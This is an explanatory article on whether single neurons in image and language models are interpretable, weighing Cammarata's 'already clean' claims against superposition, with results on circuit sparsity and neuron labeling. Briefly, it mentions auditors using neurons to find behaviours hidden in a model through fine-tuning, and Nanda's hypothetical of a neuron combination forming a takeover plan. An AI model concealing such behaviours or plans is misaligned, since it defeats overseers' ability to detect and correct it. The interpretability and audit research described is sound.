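The best-known evidence against reading single neurons as named features comes from a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to the original description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, which would force unrelated features to share neurons.

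In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a label. It then used the label alone to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. A label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. By the most generous count, which used a mixture of random passages and passages with strong activations, 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had a score above 0.7, the level at which predictions account for about half of the variance in activations.

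This procedure tests the label together with the model that wrote it and the model that used it. A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 failed to find its meaning. But the result was consistent with the low interpretability scores that neurons received in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model the same year.

### Circuits made of neurons

Even if neurons are hard to name, a small number of them might be enough to explain a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder latents on this point in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly 460,000 MLP neurons, and found similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

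The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Four sets of sentences ranged from simple ones like this to ones with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each set, Arora and colleagues used 300 sentence pairs to choose a circuit, a small group of units that should account for the behaviour, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

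They measured the model's preference m as the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. To test a circuit, they set every unit of the same type outside it to its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with all units − m with no units),

where "no units" means that all of them are set to their averages. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone prefers it by 3.6 and the model without any units has no preference, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's own units to their averages and leaving the rest alone. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1, and removing it brings the preference close to 0.

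About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, so neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of autoencoder latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents for two reasons. First, they had used the MLP layer's outputs instead of its neurons. No nonlinearity acts on those outputs one at a time, so their coordinates have no special meaning, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. Second, the usual method of estimating each unit's importance is noisy in deep models, and with it neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents. A newer method, which treats the nonlinearities as fixed multipliers on each input, removed this difference.

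One can find 200 important neurons without knowing what any of them responds to, so this result shows how large the circuits are but not whether their neurons can be named. The sentences were also simple and built from templates. Arora and colleagues therefore traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an example that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with cross-layer transcoders. They found 257 important neurons and, using automatic labels from earlier work, sorted the 23 with especially meaningful labels into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

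Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions.

The same two-step reasoning therefore appears in a different model without a learned dictionary. But the names of individual neurons are less precise than the names of the groups. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is labeled "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

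### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

The debate reached a much wider audience on 15 October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own early evidence. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce much of that evidence. He returned to the pictures that most strongly activate the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that they share a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

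We can test the name "V shape" on pictures of other things. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit the neuron. We could not have predicted any of this from "cat or car". However, "V shape" may be too broad, since it implies an equally strong response to a plain letter V. It also has to account for the cat legs in the original description.

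Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a more modest claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes. It leaves open how much of the response depends on the shape and how much on the objects.

The essay's main alternative to superposition is what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one concept and adds others during training, each related to something it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses, which contained "pr" words when decoded.

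He gives a separate explanation for InceptionV1's last layer, where early researchers could interpret almost no neurons. He attributes the problem mainly to flaws in the architecture, and says weak interpretability tools made it look worse. He retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. If neurons had mixed features for lack of room, the mixing should have persisted in a network of the same size. But this result does not give names to the original network's neurons.

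### What the audits counted

Cammarata also revisited GPT-2 XL using modern AI tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in recent language models can be strongly active in either direction because they multiply two weighted sums:

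a(x) = SiLU(g·x)·(u·x), where SiLU(t) = t·sigmoid(t).

The first factor works like a gate. If g·x is 3, the gate is 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when u·x is 2 and −5.7 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −3, the gate is only −0.14, so the activation stays close to zero for both values of u·x. Positive and negative activations push the model's running total in opposite directions, so they can have quite different effects.

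Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look cleaner. A neuron that is strongly positive on text about cats and strongly negative on invoices counts as two clean poles, although it responds to two unrelated things. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would be clean in only 81% of neurons. This issue hardly arises in GPT-2 XL, whose nonlinearity does not allow large negative activations.

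There is no fixed rule for what counts as one main job. Cammarata notes that the percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He treats these as offshoots of one job, while a stricter reader might count three. Some apparent extra meanings were errors from his tools, which used only the preceding text and so did not show that the same neuron often signals that the next word is "boat".

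Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think the work significantly changes the big picture. The newsletter thezvi calls the essay a solid contribution but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

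Those two figures come from different models, units and tests. Comparing the two studies of GPT-2 XL removes most of the first two differences, but not the third. The 2023 test required a label to predict how strongly a neuron would respond to each token, while the audit required someone to judge whether the neuron had one main meaning. The *Titanic* neuron could pass the audit but fail the 2023 test, because a label that mentioned only the ship would miss its weaker responses. The rise from 1.7% to about 70% is therefore partly due to better tools and partly to an easier test, but we can't tell how much each contributed without applying the 2023 test to new labels.

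Cammarata anticipates some of these objections in the essay. He says that no single score matters much, and that he included one because early reviewers wanted a rough figure. He is more interested in why several things share a neuron. If a neuron means two or three things, he would call it one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network presumably groups them because they are similar for its purposes. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. This is a reasonable reply to the concern that neurons are hopelessly tangled, but it gives less support for using a label to predict a neuron's behaviour.

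### Testing neurons by prediction and removal

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), includes tests of prediction. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many blocks of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts to zero on every token, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a name that describes a neuron's strong activations covers most of what the model uses.

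They then sorted each neuron's activity into modes, which are groups of occasions on which similar earlier neurons drive the neuron and similar later neurons use its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more effect than the rest. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This definition relies less on a reader's judgment of what belongs together than the essay's "one main job" does. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

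Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it, and other tests checked the descriptions:

- Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way.
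- The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because a label that is much too broad can pass it. For example, "place names in the United States" would separate most passages about Colorado from random text. The second test is closer to what a reader of the network wants, because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron. None of the three tests is the correlation test from 2023, so they don't provide the missing comparison.

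The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it generalises by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on a token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number also rose with model size in the three other dense (not mixture-of-experts) families.

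Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out a block of neurons that is active on every token. inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when that block is included, although a better ranking lowers the share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by type. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether the same is true of Goodfire's model.

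The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku shortened the expansion to a few hundred latents per token, but it left a sizeable reconstruction error. Neurons reproduce the layer exactly, but a nearly complete account of one token in a large model requires hundreds of thousands of them. A short list of neurons is possible mainly when the question is narrow, as with the 200 that handle subject–verb agreement.

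### Naming neurons by what they write

A neuron's meaning can also depend on whether we look at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Its automatic label, written from the passages that activate it, doesn't include "John".

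Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the running total at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. Studies of inputs suggest much more mixing, but this result covers only outputs, which have much less room to vary because each neuron always writes along the same direction, with either sign. The result also does not show that "John" is a single concept to the model, because later layers may use other information to distinguish the tool from the apostle.

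*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests how useful neurons are in practice. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in a model through fine-tuning. Neurons thus provide some of the benefits of a learned dictionary without having to train one.

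### From single neurons to their combinations

Even if we could name every neuron accurately, we might not be able to predict what a network will do. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately absurd example from Nanda, in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Such combinations would be hard to check, because a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs and a plan could depend on much larger groups.

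Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another, as in a crossword. Each neuron we understand limits what its neighbours can plausibly mean, so he argues that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about most. He expects a concept like deception to consist of finer parts, which researchers will discover only by looking at the network itself. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls that claim highly speculative.

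There is some evidence that neurons can be understood in groups. Arora and colleagues correctly predicted the effects of changing whole groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit, and Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's modes by its connections. But both teams started from a particular behaviour or neuron. Nobody has used a set of neuron names to predict an unexpected behaviour of a large model.

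The choice of text also limits how far a neuron's description can be trusted. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability was originally meant partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A neuron's description can be accurate on ordinary text and still fail on the rare input where it matters, just as a dictionary with a small average error can omit a dangerous feature.

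*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Hilton's is about explaining a whole network, while Cammarata's is about whether single units have a recognisable main role.

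### What would show superposition?

A neuron can respond to both cats and cars without superposition, because superposition is a property of a whole layer rather than a single neuron. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. Features may be orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons. They may be encoded nonlinearly, for example with a weak activation meaning one thing and a strong activation another. Or the network may represent things compositionally, without a separate feature for each.

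Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are (1, 1) for a cat and (1, −1) for a car. The first neuron responds equally to both, so it looks polysemantic, even though the layer has as many neurons as features and a later layer can separate the two features perfectly. Half the sum of the activations gives the cat feature, and half the difference gives the car feature. A neuron may also respond to both because it detects something they share. If the network describes a cat as a V shape with fur and a car as a V shape with metal, a V-shape neuron will respond to both.

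Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about several experiments:

| Experiment | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from new random weights | Cats share a neuron with something else | Cats tend to share a neuron with cars again |
| Make the network smaller | Neurons combine more unrelated things | Neurons cover broader concepts, such as all cars |
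| Follow a neuron during training | New meanings need no link to old ones | New meanings branch off from old ones |
| Trace what later layers read | They combine neurons to recover each hidden feature | They use what the neuron's meanings have in common |

Cammarata has evidence on the second and third. He trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. When he retrained the original architecture and tracked its least legible neurons, they grew into adjacent concepts.

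These observations support his account but don't prove it, because superposition can also group related features together. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of words, and the networks arranged overlapping features into clusters of related meaning. A neuron in such a cluster would respond to similar things even though the layer stored more features than it had neurons.

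The last experiment in the table is the most informative because it tests the definition directly. A layer is in superposition if later layers separately use more features than it has neurons, whatever those neurons look like. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread across neurons and later recovered. This removes an important piece of evidence for superposition among neurons, but reinterpreting one circuit doesn't show that no such circuit exists.

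Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence on the other side. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covered. But these extra detectors need not be extra features, because the angle of a curve varies continuously and an autoencoder can cut such a feature into several pieces, as happened with line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same caution applies to the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, where 4,096 latents described 512 neurons.

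Both sides could be right about different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream (the model's running total) but not among the MLP neurons. She argues that the residual stream has much more to compress and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components that yielded fewer active MLP components than neurons. If she is right, researchers would still need a learned dictionary to read the residual stream, but could read the MLP layers one neuron at a time.
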